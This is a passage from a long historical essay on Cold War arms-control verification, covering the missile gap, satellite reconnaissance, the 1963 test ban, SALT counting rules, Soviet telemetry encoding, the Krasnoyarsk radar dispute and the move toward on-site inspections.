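The agencies claimed good coverage of just over 50 percent of the areas where ICBM bases were most likely. That was enough to rule out a large force but not a small one. Suppose the Soviets had 144 working launchers at 18 bases, and each base had an even chance of being in the photographed half. The chance that all 18 were in the other half would be about 1 in 262,000. With six bases, or 48 launchers, it would be 1 in 64, and with two bases it would be 1 in 4, so it made sense to allow for a few undiscovered bases.

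The calculation assumes that analysts would recognize a base and that the Soviets had not happened to place their bases in areas the satellites missed. It would be wrong if ICBMs were hidden inside ordinary buildings, such as monasteries. But the first Soviet ICBM would have been very hard to hide this way, because it needed a rail line, storage for at least five large tank cars of propellant per missile, and heavy equipment to raise it upright.

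The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented from the September estimate. He thought the Soviets had about 50 ICBM launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. He argued that they could have adapted the new pads to fire the older missile, which had performed well in tests, and that their aggressive foreign policy implied a substantial force. Adapting the pads was technically possible, but the other agencies believed the Soviets would have had to redesign much of the equipment for checking, lifting and fueling the missile. Soviet foreign policy was poor evidence of strength because Khrushchev was bluffing.

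The same photographs confirmed that the Soviet Union had a large missile force aimed at Europe. Analysts identified about 50 sites, with some 200 pads, between the Baltic and southern Ukraine. They estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 operational launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles (about 1,300 and 2,000 km). This was essentially the same as their June estimate, but they were now much more confident in it. They had also believed that these missiles were deployed in mobile units, but the photographs showed that most or all of them used fixed sites.

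### Penkovsky and the missile tests

The agencies also had a source inside the Soviet military. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in military intelligence, contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. In a report dated May 16, 1961, he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted people to think he had a huge ICBM force, when the force was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because its whole economy served that aim.

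The June estimate mentioned a similar secret report, probably from Penkovsky, in a footnote. According to the report, several senior Soviet officers connected with missiles had dismissed the suggestion of "hundreds" of ICBMs as idle talk. One source's word, especially secondhand, was not enough to overturn four years of estimates. Penkovsky also gave the CIA thousands of pages of Soviet military documents before the Soviets arrested him in late 1962.

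Evidence from the test range helped explain why there were so few bases. In October 1960 a new type of ICBM exploded at Tyuratam and killed many people. Moscow announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of flights to the range that month and slowly worked out what had happened. Launches in early 1961 then confirmed that the Soviets were testing a replacement for their first ICBM. The replacement used storable fuel instead of the supercooled fuel that crews could not leave in the first missile for long.

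General Charles Cabell, the CIA's acting director, gave the White House the new explanation in September 1961. He wrote in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61* (Cabell, 1961) that Soviet leaders had recognized how cumbersome their first ICBM was and had chosen to deploy only a few, although they could have built many more. The earlier estimates may have been roughly right about what Soviet factories could produce, but the analysts had not known that the leadership had decided to wait.

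It is hard to say how much the satellites did to end the missile gap. In early 1960, before Corona returned any film, the working group had found no bases beyond the test range, and by May 1961 Penkovsky had correctly reported that the Soviets had few missiles. But in June the agencies still estimated 50 to 100 launchers. All of them except the Air Force accepted a low number only after the summer's satellite photographs.

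### Gilpatric's speech

Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, but his own Pentagon soon began to doubt it. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, recalled in an interview archived by the Boston broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded that the gap was in America's favor. McNamara told reporters so at an informal meeting, which embarrassed the White House. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported that the Republican National Committee's newspaper called the missile gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign". The NSA memoir, however, points out that Kennedy had repeated what the intelligence agencies believed at the time.

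By autumn the administration had a reason to speak openly, because Khrushchev was threatening Western access to Berlin and his threats carried more weight if people believed in his missiles. On September 25, four days after the revised estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop reported that the Soviets had well under 50 ICBMs. On October 21, Gilpatric delivered his *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1961) to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. Kennedy and the State Department had both approved the text, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*.

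Gilpatric said the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to take Kremlin boasts at face value. He did not explain how anyone had seen through it, and the U.S. government did not admit to using spy satellites until 1978. He said an enemy who provoked American nuclear retaliation would be committing "an act of self-destruction" (Realtime1960s, *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed*). He also claimed the United States could do at least as much damage after absorbing a Soviet attack as the Soviets could do by striking first.

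Gilpatric said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the speech had two purposes, one concerning the Soviet Union and Berlin and the other the NATO allies. The history blog Weapons and Warfare adds that American officials showed the allies photographs in briefings that Soviet intelligence was almost certain to hear about.

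### The Soviet reaction and Cuba

The speech came during a Communist Party congress in Moscow, where Khrushchev was already arguing publicly with the Chinese. According to Weapons and Warfare, the organizers moved defense minister Rodion Malinovsky's speech up to October 23 so that he could reply.

A year later Khrushchev was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Many historians think the exposure of his weakness was one of his motives. According to the September estimate, he had very few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory and hundreds that could reach only Europe and other nearby regions. From Cuba, a missile with a range of 1,100 nautical miles could hit Washington. In his memoirs Khrushchev gave the defense of Cuba against an American invasion as his main reason, and added that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power. The United States had sponsored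 an invasion of Cuba in April 1961, so he probably had both reasons. Gilpatric's speech may have made evening out the balance more urgent, but Khrushchev had known long before the speech how few ICBMs he had.

In Section 1's example of North and South, a camera that finds no missiles allows North to hold off. The example leaves out what happens to South when North sees how weak South is. Khrushchev had used secrecy to get some of the benefits of a large missile force without paying for one. Once the Americans had counted his launchers, he had to find real missiles or accept a weaker position.

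### Why the American buildup continued

The United States also continued its missile buildup after the September estimate. In March 1961 Kennedy had asked Congress to speed up two new programs, the land-based Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris, and he went ahead with both. By the Cuban crisis of October 1962 the country had 170 ICBMs and about 600 B-52 bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence*. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers in the summer of 1962. By 1967 the American force had grown to 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines.

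The September estimate gave officials a reason to continue. It still judged that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable, and that from about 1963 they could add 100 or even 150 a year. Satellite photographs showing that a base did not exist yet could not rule out its construction in 1964. American missiles also took years to produce, so waiting until new Soviet bases appeared in the photographs carried some risk.

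Whatever the Soviet total, a country that did not intend to strike first needed enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, as Time pointed out during the row over McNamara's remark. Comparing the two sides' ICBMs was a poor way to judge whether it had enough. This argument favored missiles in underground silos and on submarines, which were harder to destroy than bombers parked at an airfield. It did not obviously require a thousand Minuteman missiles against a few dozen Soviet launchers.

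The new evidence may still have limited the buildup. Kaplan writes that the Air Force had hoped for several thousand ICBMs, and a large Soviet force was its main justification. McNamara stopped at 1,000 Minutemen, and he would have found it harder to refuse more if the official estimate had still forecast hundreds of Soviet launchers by 1962.

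## Agreements limited to what could be seen from outside, 1963–1972

By 1962 the United States could find and count Soviet missile launchers from orbit, but the Soviet Union still refused to admit inspectors. Over the next ten years the two governments reached agreements by choosing limits that each could check from outside the other's territory. In 1963 they banned the nuclear tests that distant instruments could detect and left out the ones that instruments might miss. In 1972 they limited missile launchers and radars, which satellites could photograph, and did not count missiles or warheads.

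### Three inspections or seven

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere gives off a bright flash and radioactive debris that drifts across borders. Perry (1977) judged in *Breakout Warning* that the technology of 1950 was good enough to police a ban on tests in the air, the oceans and outer space. The study was a top-secret RAND report for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), and the government released it in 2025.

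Underground tests were harder to check. From far away, an underground explosion shows up mainly as a tremor, and a small one could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States and Britain therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union and look for signs of drilling or traces of radioactivity.

The two sides argued for years about how many inspections to allow. According to Time, the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960, against an American figure of 20. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". It suggested that each side rely instead on its "existing national technical means", and later treaties took up most of that phrase. In a letter to Kennedy on December 19, 1962, Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections but would allow only two or three, according to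 the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. In February 1963 the Americans came down to seven. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

Suppose that seismographs leave 70 unexplained tremors in a year and that one of them is a secret test. Seven visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 10 percent chance of including the right one, and three visits would have about a 4 percent chance. If there were five secret tests, the chance of catching at least one would be about 42 percent with seven visits and 20 percent with three. Real inspectors would do better, because they would start with the tremors that looked most like explosions. Seven visits were clearly better than three, but a state planning a single test might have risked either.

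Both sides also had reasons that had little to do with detecting tests. Western governments thought a weak control system would set a bad precedent for later agreements, according to ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomats. Perry writes that the Soviet Union would accept a few token visits but still objected to anything wider.

In July 1963 Khrushchev signaled that he would accept a test ban that did not cover underground tests, which the Western governments had long offered as an alternative. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that this removed the need for inspectors. Talks opened in Moscow on July 15. Negotiators initialed the text on July 25, and the foreign ministers signed it on August 5, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The treaty contains no inspection provisions. The United States watched for violations partly with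 its Vela satellites, which could detect the flash of a nuclear explosion in the air or in space. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* calls them, in effect, the first satellites used to verify a treaty.

The drawback was that both countries could go on testing underground, and they did so until the early 1990s. Perry thought that by 1975 seismographs could probably tell a single explosion from an earthquake. They still could not reliably tell the difference if a state timed a series of explosions to imitate a large earthquake.

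### The missile freeze that failed in 1964

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that both sides freeze their strategic forces at existing levels. The freeze would have covered ICBMs, medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defenses. The Americans asked for extensive inspections to enforce it, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal.

Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show that American officials doubted their own proposal for a freeze. Soviet inspectors who examined re-entry vehicles, which carry a missile's warheads back through the atmosphere, might learn how American warheads and decoys worked. The officials decided that inspections of the factories making these vehicles were not in the American interest. But they also concluded that they could not tell whether the Soviet Union was complying without more observation, so no version of the freeze was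 both acceptable to them and verifiable.

SALT I, the pair of agreements reached in 1972 at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze many of the same weapons without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute its success to better satellites, but the Soviet force had also changed. Perry thought a freeze had no real chance in 1964 because the Soviet Union was so far behind and so many people knew it. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more ICBM launchers than the United States, a lead that a freeze would preserve. Better satellites can explain why the Americans stopped insisting on inspectors, but not why the Soviets became willing to stop building silos.

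### What satellites could do by 1969

In 1964, analysts could already count Soviet launchers in American satellite images. Over the next five years the images became much more detailed, and analysts became confident enough to say that the Soviet Union had built nothing new.

Corona continued to photograph large areas. GAMBIT, a second type of satellite that first flew in 1963, took close-up pictures of places Corona had found. Analysts used the close-ups to calculate things like a missile's range or the load a bomber could carry. By 1967 or 1968, according to Perry, GAMBIT's best pictures showed objects as small as about 50 centimeters.

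In 1968 an American intelligence report stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. The analysts could write this because they believed Corona satellites would have photographed any new complex. In September 1961 the agencies still had to allow for a few undiscovered bases.

Officials accepted only gradually that they could rely on satellites alone. ACDA first argued in 1965 that satellites could verify limits on the number and kinds of missile launchers. Perry recounts that in October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, said publicly that the United States could avoid the inspection problem by relying on "our own unilateral capability". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected in the spring of 1968. They argued that verification would take satellites away from other intelligence work, and that nobody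 could be sure of detecting a violation early enough to respond. Accusing the Soviets from photographs would also reveal what the satellites could see.

In August 1968 the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and defense policy, accepted reliance on national technical means but still told negotiators to ask for inspections where photographs were ambiguous. That month the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, which delayed the talks until November 1969. In 1970 the Soviet delegation rejected every proposal for on-site inspection and would discuss only a clause that let either side request an inspection and the other refuse it. The Soviet government had, however, accepted inspection in treaties on Antarctica and the Moon, where no inspector would enter Soviet territory.

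The American SALT proposals depended partly on HEXAGON, a satellite that had not yet flown. It was supposed to cover as much ground as Corona in about as much detail as GAMBIT. In the spring of 1969 the Nixon administration canceled it to save money. Roland Inlow, a CIA official, then pointed out that the proposals all assumed HEXAGON would be available to search large areas. Nixon reversed the decision and canceled the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a crewed reconnaissance satellite, instead. HEXAGON first flew in June 1971. It photographed a strip about 300 nautical miles (550 km) wide and could show objects about 2.5 feet across.

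The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites, was more cautious than the negotiators. It sent an officer to the American group working on verification, and a colleague wrote in 1970 that the officer needed to "temper the optimism which all parties seem to evidence", according to The Space Review. The NRO estimated that in the worst case, monitoring an agreement would require launching six HEXAGON and six GAMBIT satellites a year instead of four of each. The extra HEXAGON flights would have searched towns and cities for mobile missile defenses.

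Still, when Corona ended in 1972, CIA director Richard Helms said that confidence in intelligence estimates had allowed Nixon to enter the talks and sign the treaty. He was praising his own agency's program, but the record of American decisions from 1965 to 1970 largely supports him.

### What the 1972 agreements counted

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze part of each side's offensive force for five years.

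*The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) quotes Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, arguing to members of Congress for limits on missile defenses. Kissinger argued that if each side built a nationwide defense, the other would want more missiles and warheads to get through it, which would lead to demands for more defenses. The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one at an ICBM field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also banned ABM systems based at sea, in the air or in space, and restricted large radars.

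A new ABM site would have been fairly easy to find, because satellites could photograph its launchers and radars, but a disguised one would have been harder. Some American officials feared that the Soviet Union would secretly upgrade the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile, to shoot down ballistic missiles. In June 1970 a Soviet official told the Americans that the upgrade would require replacing virtually every component, as CIA analysts had long believed.

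The negotiators dealt with the remaining doubt by restricting tests. The treaty barred both sides from testing anti-aircraft systems against ballistic missiles, and the United States listed the kinds of test it would count as violations, such as firing an anti-aircraft missile to a height no aircraft could reach. General Lew Allen of the NRO noted that this committed the United States to detecting such tests. He expected difficulty because crews often fired anti-aircraft missiles without telemetry, so there might be no signal to intercept.

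Domestic politics and existing construction, as well as monitoring, influenced the ABM limits. Congress was reluctant to pay for the larger system that Nixon wanted, and in August 1969 funding survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. The two permitted sites also matched what the Soviet Union was already building around Moscow and the United States in North Dakota.

The Interim Agreement was more closely tied to the satellites. It banned construction of new fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with about 1,618, by the American count, including those under construction. It also capped submarine missile tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. To reach its cap, each side had to retire older launchers.

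The limits on launchers were a counting rule, which counts something visible in place of something hidden. A missile can sit in a warehouse or travel under a cover, but a silo can't move, and a large submarine takes years to build in a known shipyard. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 1964 proposal would have frozen missiles, and that negotiators switched to limiting launchers because satellites could reliably observe them.

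| What the 1972 agreements limited | What satellites could photograph | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ICBM launchers | Silos, finished or under construction | Spare missiles in storage |
| Missile tubes on submarines | Submarines in shipyards and ports | Warheads on each missile |
| Silo size, which could grow by no more than 15 percent | The width of the opening | The missile's accuracy |
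| ABM sites | Launchers and large radars | Upgraded anti-aircraft missiles |

Counting launchers also made military sense, since a missile in a warehouse is not ready to fire. But each side could still replace old missiles with better ones and put more warheads on them. The Interim Agreement did not limit bombers or mobile ICBMs.

### Three promises about monitoring

Article XII of the ABM Treaty contains three promises about monitoring, and Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats them almost word for word. First, each side would check compliance using the national technical means "at its disposal", in keeping with international law. Second, neither side would interfere with the other's national technical means when used in this way. Third, neither side would use deliberate concealment that hindered verification, although both could continue their existing construction, assembly, conversion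 and overhaul practices.

The first promise gave treaty approval to both countries' satellites. The second made attacking a satellite a violation. Perry thought that obvious interference would clearly signal that arms control had failed. Under the third promise, a new cover over a silo could be a violation regardless of what was underneath. The exception weakened this promise, because the Soviet Union already hid much of its military work and could argue that it was only continuing as before.

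Neither agreement mentions satellites. The United States still kept its spy satellites officially secret, and the NRO opposed any statement that it operated them. But members of Congress and the public needed reassurance that the government could check compliance with a treaty. In May 1969 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, proposed an openly acknowledged satellite solely for verification, which could provide evidence for accusations of violations without exposing the secret satellites. The administration rejected his proposal. William Harris, a colleague of Perry's at RAND, later argued that naming an official verification satellite would weaken the legal protection of all the others. The phrase "national technical means" covered every system without describing any.

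The Soviet Union at first protested that spying from orbit was illegal, but in July 1963, according to Perry, Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that satellites could replace inspectors in checking a test ban. By late 1970 the Soviet delegation at SALT wanted protection for Soviet satellites, which the country increasingly relied on to watch China and the Middle East. Yet the Soviet Union also kept its ability to attack other satellites. It tested an anti-satellite weapon in October 1970, and the agreements did not specify whether developing one counted as interference.

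The Soviets also maintained that national technical means did not include espionage, and gave the U-2 as an example. American negotiators decided not to ask why a camera in an aircraft was spying and a camera in orbit was not. By 1970 GAMBIT's photographs were roughly as detailed as those from the U-2 that Powers had flown. Perry suspected that Soviet officials did not know this, since their own satellites could not distinguish objects smaller than about two meters. If he was right, they might later have declared GAMBIT an espionage device and denied it protection. The Americans had considered stating for the record that current satellite operations were legal. In February 1972 the Soviets warned that they would answer any such statement by saying the article needed no interpretation, and the American agencies disagreed about whether to go ahead.

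The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions that photographs could not settle. This joint American and Soviet body met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. Either side could ask about a suspicious activity, and the other could offer an explanation. The commission also dealt with accidental interference and worked out how to dismantle old launchers. It had no inspectors and could not rule that either side had broken the treaty.

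One of the commission's first cases began in 1973, when the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design. These would have violated the Interim Agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviets told the commission that the silos were underground control centers, and the Americans accepted this after watching the construction continue. Perry still thought that the Soviets had kept to the letter of the ban on new silos but ignored its spirit.

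### How soon a hidden silo field would be found

Suppose the Soviet Union had decided in 1973 to build 300 extra silos in secret, in five fields of 60. A single field would hardly have been worth the risk, adding less than 4 percent to the Soviet ICBM force. Workers at each field would have had to clear land, lay roads and dig. Assume this work took 18 months, the lower figure American analysts had used for Soviet missile bases in 1961.

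Assume also that an American satellite tries to photograph each field once a month. Perry gives the average cloud cover over the Soviet Union as 60 percent, so each attempt might have a 40 percent chance of a clear picture. The chance of missing a particular field three months in a row is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. The chance of missing all five fields in that time is about 1 in 2,100. A single field would have a 1 percent chance of going unseen for nine months.

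The United States would therefore almost certainly learn of the project at least a year before the silos were ready. That would not be enough time to develop a new ICBM, which according to Perry took four to eight years from design to deployment. But the United States could demand an explanation in the Standing Consultative Commission, withdraw from the agreement or order more of the missiles it was already producing. It would also still have its missiles on submarines, which extra Soviet silos would do little to threaten.

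American negotiators relied on similar reasoning. Perry lists their assumptions: satellites could provide conclusive evidence of a violation, the Soviet Union could not hide a buildup long enough to upset the balance, and it would not seriously try as long as its leaders believed this. The last assumption required Soviet leaders to have a fairly good idea of what American satellites could see, but the NRO tried to keep that secret.

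The calculation is too optimistic in some ways. Cloudy months tend to cluster, so three failed attempts in a row are more likely than calculated, and a broken satellite could leave a longer gap. Analysts also have to recognize what they are looking at. Perry describes underground Soviet grain stores that appeared in satellite photographs for several years before information from an emigrant helped analysts identify them. Silos were more familiar, and 300 of them would have been hard to overlook. Perry was more worried about weapons that the Soviet Union could prepare indoors and then deploy within nine months. Mobile missiles were an obvious candidate because they needed little new construction.

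### The warheads nobody counted

A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested any when it signed the 1972 agreements. According to Perry, the Americans refused to limit MIRVs because national technical means could not verify compliance.

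This was a good reason for not limiting MIRVs already in silos, since a satellite cannot see inside a missile's nose cone. It was a weaker reason for not banning flight tests, which were much easier to observe. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA and ACDA official, told senators in April 1970 that no country would replace reliable missiles with partly tested ones and then consider starting a nuclear war. If he was right, a test ban could have stopped MIRVs without anyone having to look inside a silo. Perry thought Scoville exaggerated, because both superpowers had deployed missiles before they finished testing them.

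A ban on MIRV tests could also have prohibited the satellites that would have monitored it. A missile with MIRVs releases several objects in space, and so did American reconnaissance satellites when they returned film in capsules. Corona and GAMBIT each carried two capsules by 1969, and HEXAGON would carry four. In October 1969 Allen, then a colonel, reported that the NRO had tried and failed to find a definition that would ban MIRV tests but allow film capsules. Capsules usually slowed down at a higher altitude than warheads, but an engineer could test a MIRV with vehicles that behaved like capsules. The Space Review quotes another NRO officer who worried that a test ban would bind only the United States, because Congress would never pay for secret tests.

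The United States also wanted MIRVs for military reasons. According to Burr, Kissinger advised Nixon in May 1969 that a ban would leave fewer warheads for retaliation after a Soviet first strike. Inspectors could have checked a ban by opening missiles' nose cones, but Perry doubted that the Americans would have let Soviet inspectors open theirs. The verification problem was real, but the American government had little reason to try hard to solve it while the United States was ahead.

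The ABM Treaty removed one of the main arguments for MIRVs, that the United States needed many warheads to get through a Soviet defense. Deployments continued anyway, and by 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman missiles with three warheads each. It had 1,054 ICBM launchers, the same number as in 1972, but they now held 2,154 warheads.

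## Mobile missiles, compliance disputes and Soviet acceptance of inspectors, 1973–1987

The 1972 agreements counted launchers because satellites could photograph them. Over the next decade, the Soviet Union put several warheads on many of its missiles, encoded the signals from its missile tests and deployed a missile that traveled by road. American officials argued with Moscow and with one another about how much they were failing to detect. By the end of 1987, the Soviet Union had agreed to let inspectors into its missile bases, and the United States had withdrawn part of its demand for inspections.

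### Complaints under the 1972 agreements

Most of the early American complaints concerned things that satellites had already photographed. Besides the unfamiliar silos of 1973, the two sides disputed the dismantling of old launchers. The Interim Agreement required the Soviet Union to dismantle one old launcher for each new submarine missile tube above a total of 740. By 1976 it had to dismantle 51 and was late with 41 of them. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), Soviet officials admitted the delay in the Standing Consultative Commission before the Americans had raised it. They promised to finish by June 1 and to keep further missile submarines out of sea trials until then, and the State Department reported that they did both.

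A new Soviet ICBM, the SS-19, caused a longer argument even though it broke no rule. The United States had wanted to stop the Soviets from replacing light ICBMs with heavy ones, which could carry more warheads. Soviet negotiators would not agree on a definition of "heavy", so the agreement instead barred enlarging silos by more than 15 percent. The Americans then declared unilaterally that they would treat any missile much bigger than the existing light ones as heavy. In early 1975 they found that the SS-19, at about 100 cubic meters, was replacing the 69-cubic-meter SS-11.

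The silos had stayed within the limit. A silo that is 15 percent wider holds about 32 percent more, because volume rises with the square of the width. One that is also 15 percent deeper holds about 52 percent more. The SS-19 was about 45 percent larger than the missile it replaced. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the agreement, said that only one dimension was supposed to grow, but the text did not make this clear. American monitoring had worked well in this case, but the negotiators had failed to get the limit they wanted into the agreement.

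### Counting rules for warheads

In *Breakout*, a secret RAND draft from about 1976, Harris wrote that negotiators could be tempted to limit the number of launchers, which they could easily check, and leave out things that mattered more but were harder to verify, such as the accuracy of the warheads on top. He also noted that the 1972 agreements protected satellites only while they were checking compliance. A state that hid something the agreements did not limit was not violating them.

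SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on June 18, 1979, limited missiles with MIRVs without requiring anyone to count the warheads on each missile. Once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if some carried a single warhead. Any launcher that had held or fired such a missile also counted toward the limit. Each side could have up to 820 launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs, within an overall ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers that was due to fall to 2,250.

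The rules could work against the side being watched. The Soviet missile fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine had 180 silos that looked much alike from above. About 120 held missiles with MIRVs, and the other 60 held older missiles with one warhead. The Soviet Union agreed to count all 180 against its limit on missiles with MIRVs.

Under the rules, a state gained nothing by falsely claiming that some of its already tested missiles carried only one warhead. But the treaty let a new ICBM carry up to ten warheads, so 820 launchers could in principle hold 8,200.

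The Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter asked it to postpone the debate after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Both governments said they would respect the main limits anyway, and they largely did until President Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

### Missile tests in code

The counting rules depended on knowing what the other side had tested, and the United States relied heavily on telemetry to find out. Telemetry is the data a missile transmits during a test flight, including measurements such as acceleration and fuel flow. Suppose a missile's last stage produces 100,000 newtons of thrust and an onboard instrument measures an acceleration of 50 meters per second squared just before the engine stops. Dividing the thrust by the acceleration gives a mass of 2,000 kilograms. Most of the fuel is gone by then, so analysts have a good idea of how heavy a payload the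 missile can carry.

In the 1970s the Soviets began encoding some of these signals. SALT II banned encoding only when it impeded verification of the treaty, which left each side to judge which signals the other needed. American officials were reluctant to give Moscow a list because it would have revealed what they could intercept and understand.

The CIA had also just lost two of its best listening posts, at Behshahr and Kabkan in northern Iran, which could pick up signals early in a missile's flight from Tyuratam. Both closed around the time of the Iranian revolution in early 1979, a few months before Carter signed SALT II. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said the United States could recover enough of the missing coverage to verify the treaty in about a year. Press accounts of secret testimony by the CIA director, Stansfield Turner, suggested that full recovery would take until 1984. National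 technical means did not need Soviet permission, but some, like these posts, needed permission from a third country. By the early 1980s the United States was getting telemetry from new posts in western China, with Chinese help.

Supporters of SALT II still believed the treaty could be verified. *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement*, published in Scientific American in February 1979, argued that American technical means could detect any Soviet attempt to gain a significant military advantage by cheating.

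The dispute over the SS-25 tested that confidence. SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM, and the Soviets had already used theirs. They said the SS-25, a mobile missile, was only an improved version of an older one. Whether that was true depended largely on its size and the weight it could lift. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984) reported that the Soviets had encoded more than 90 percent of the test data. It also repeated press reports, which it said officials had confirmed, that the Soviets were jamming American satellites during missile tests. Radars could still follow a missile in flight, but the encoding took away some of the evidence needed to settle the question.

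### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In mid-1983 American satellites photographed an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inland might also guide defensive missiles. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 km from the nearest border and faced northeast across some 4,000 km of Soviet territory.

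Soviet officials maintained for years that the radar was for tracking satellites, a use the treaty permitted anywhere. The photographs could not directly disprove this, but the building looked much like other Soviet early-warning radars and faced a poor direction for watching space. In September 1987 Soviet officials let a group of American congressmen walk through the unfinished buildings. The United States said in 1988 that it would not conclude a treaty on long-range weapons until the radar came down.

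In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Supreme Soviet that the radar was an open violation of the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government had by then agreed to tear it down. Former Soviet officials later explained that they had needed to close a gap in their warning system. Building at a legal site farther north, on permafrost, would have been much more expensive.

### Whether the disputes showed failure or success

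In January 1984 Reagan sent Congress a report listing seven Soviet violations of arms control agreements. Critics of the treaties saw a pattern in such cases. The Heritage Foundation had argued in 1978 that Americans expected both sides to honor the spirit of an agreement, while the Soviets did whatever its wording did not clearly forbid. It considered the legal merits of each case less important than what the behavior revealed about Soviet intentions. On this reasoning, a government that would build an illegal radar might be preparing something larger.

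Defenders replied that the United States had found the silos, the late dismantling and the radar with its own satellites. In its 1978 review of the complaints, the State Department conceded that some cheating might go unnoticed, but held that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to alter the nuclear balance. Krasnoyarsk fits this claim fairly well, because satellites missed the first few years of construction but found the radar long before it could operate.

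A list of detected violations cannot show how many others went undetected, which weakens the defenders' argument. The Soviet Union joined a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly built a weapons program that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call "enormous" in a history quoted by Coe and Vaynman. Western governments learned its true scale mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989. Satellites had a good record of detecting large objects built outdoors, but a laboratory that makes germ weapons can look like one that makes vaccines.

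The critics were also right that detection did not make the Soviets stop. Six years passed between the first photographs of the radar and Shevardnadze's admission.

### The SS-20

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 missile around 1977 to replace older missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. It had a range of about 5,000 km, carried three warheads and traveled on a large truck. Neither SALT agreement limited it, because it was not a strategic weapon by treaty definition. It used the first two stages of an ICBM, the SS-16, so some Americans worried that adding a third stage would let it reach the United States.

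The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) puts the Soviet force in January 1985 at no fewer than 396 launchers at operational bases. Satellites could find the bases, which had distinctive garages, but could not track every launcher. According to Coe and Vaynman, Kenneth Adelman, the agency's director, explained in 1987 that crews could move mobile launchers frequently and at night. Spare missiles were even harder to count. American officials said in March 1987 that the United States had never seen the missile itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*.

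In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe and to offer talks. Reagan proposed in November 1981 that neither side have any intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived, and the talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. Any agreement would now have to cover a weapon that satellites could not reliably count, and the United States insisted that the agreement be verifiable.

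### Inspectors in Europe and seismographs in Kazakhstan

Soviet policy on inspectors first changed at the Stockholm talks, where thirty-five countries had been meeting since January 1984 to discuss ways of making military exercises in Europe less alarming. Coe and Vaynman recount that the Politburo debated whether to accept inspections in August 1986. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation, argued that inspections would let the Soviet Union learn important things about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would find Soviet divisions weak and disorganized and would "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him, and he then traveled to Stockholm to announce the new policy.

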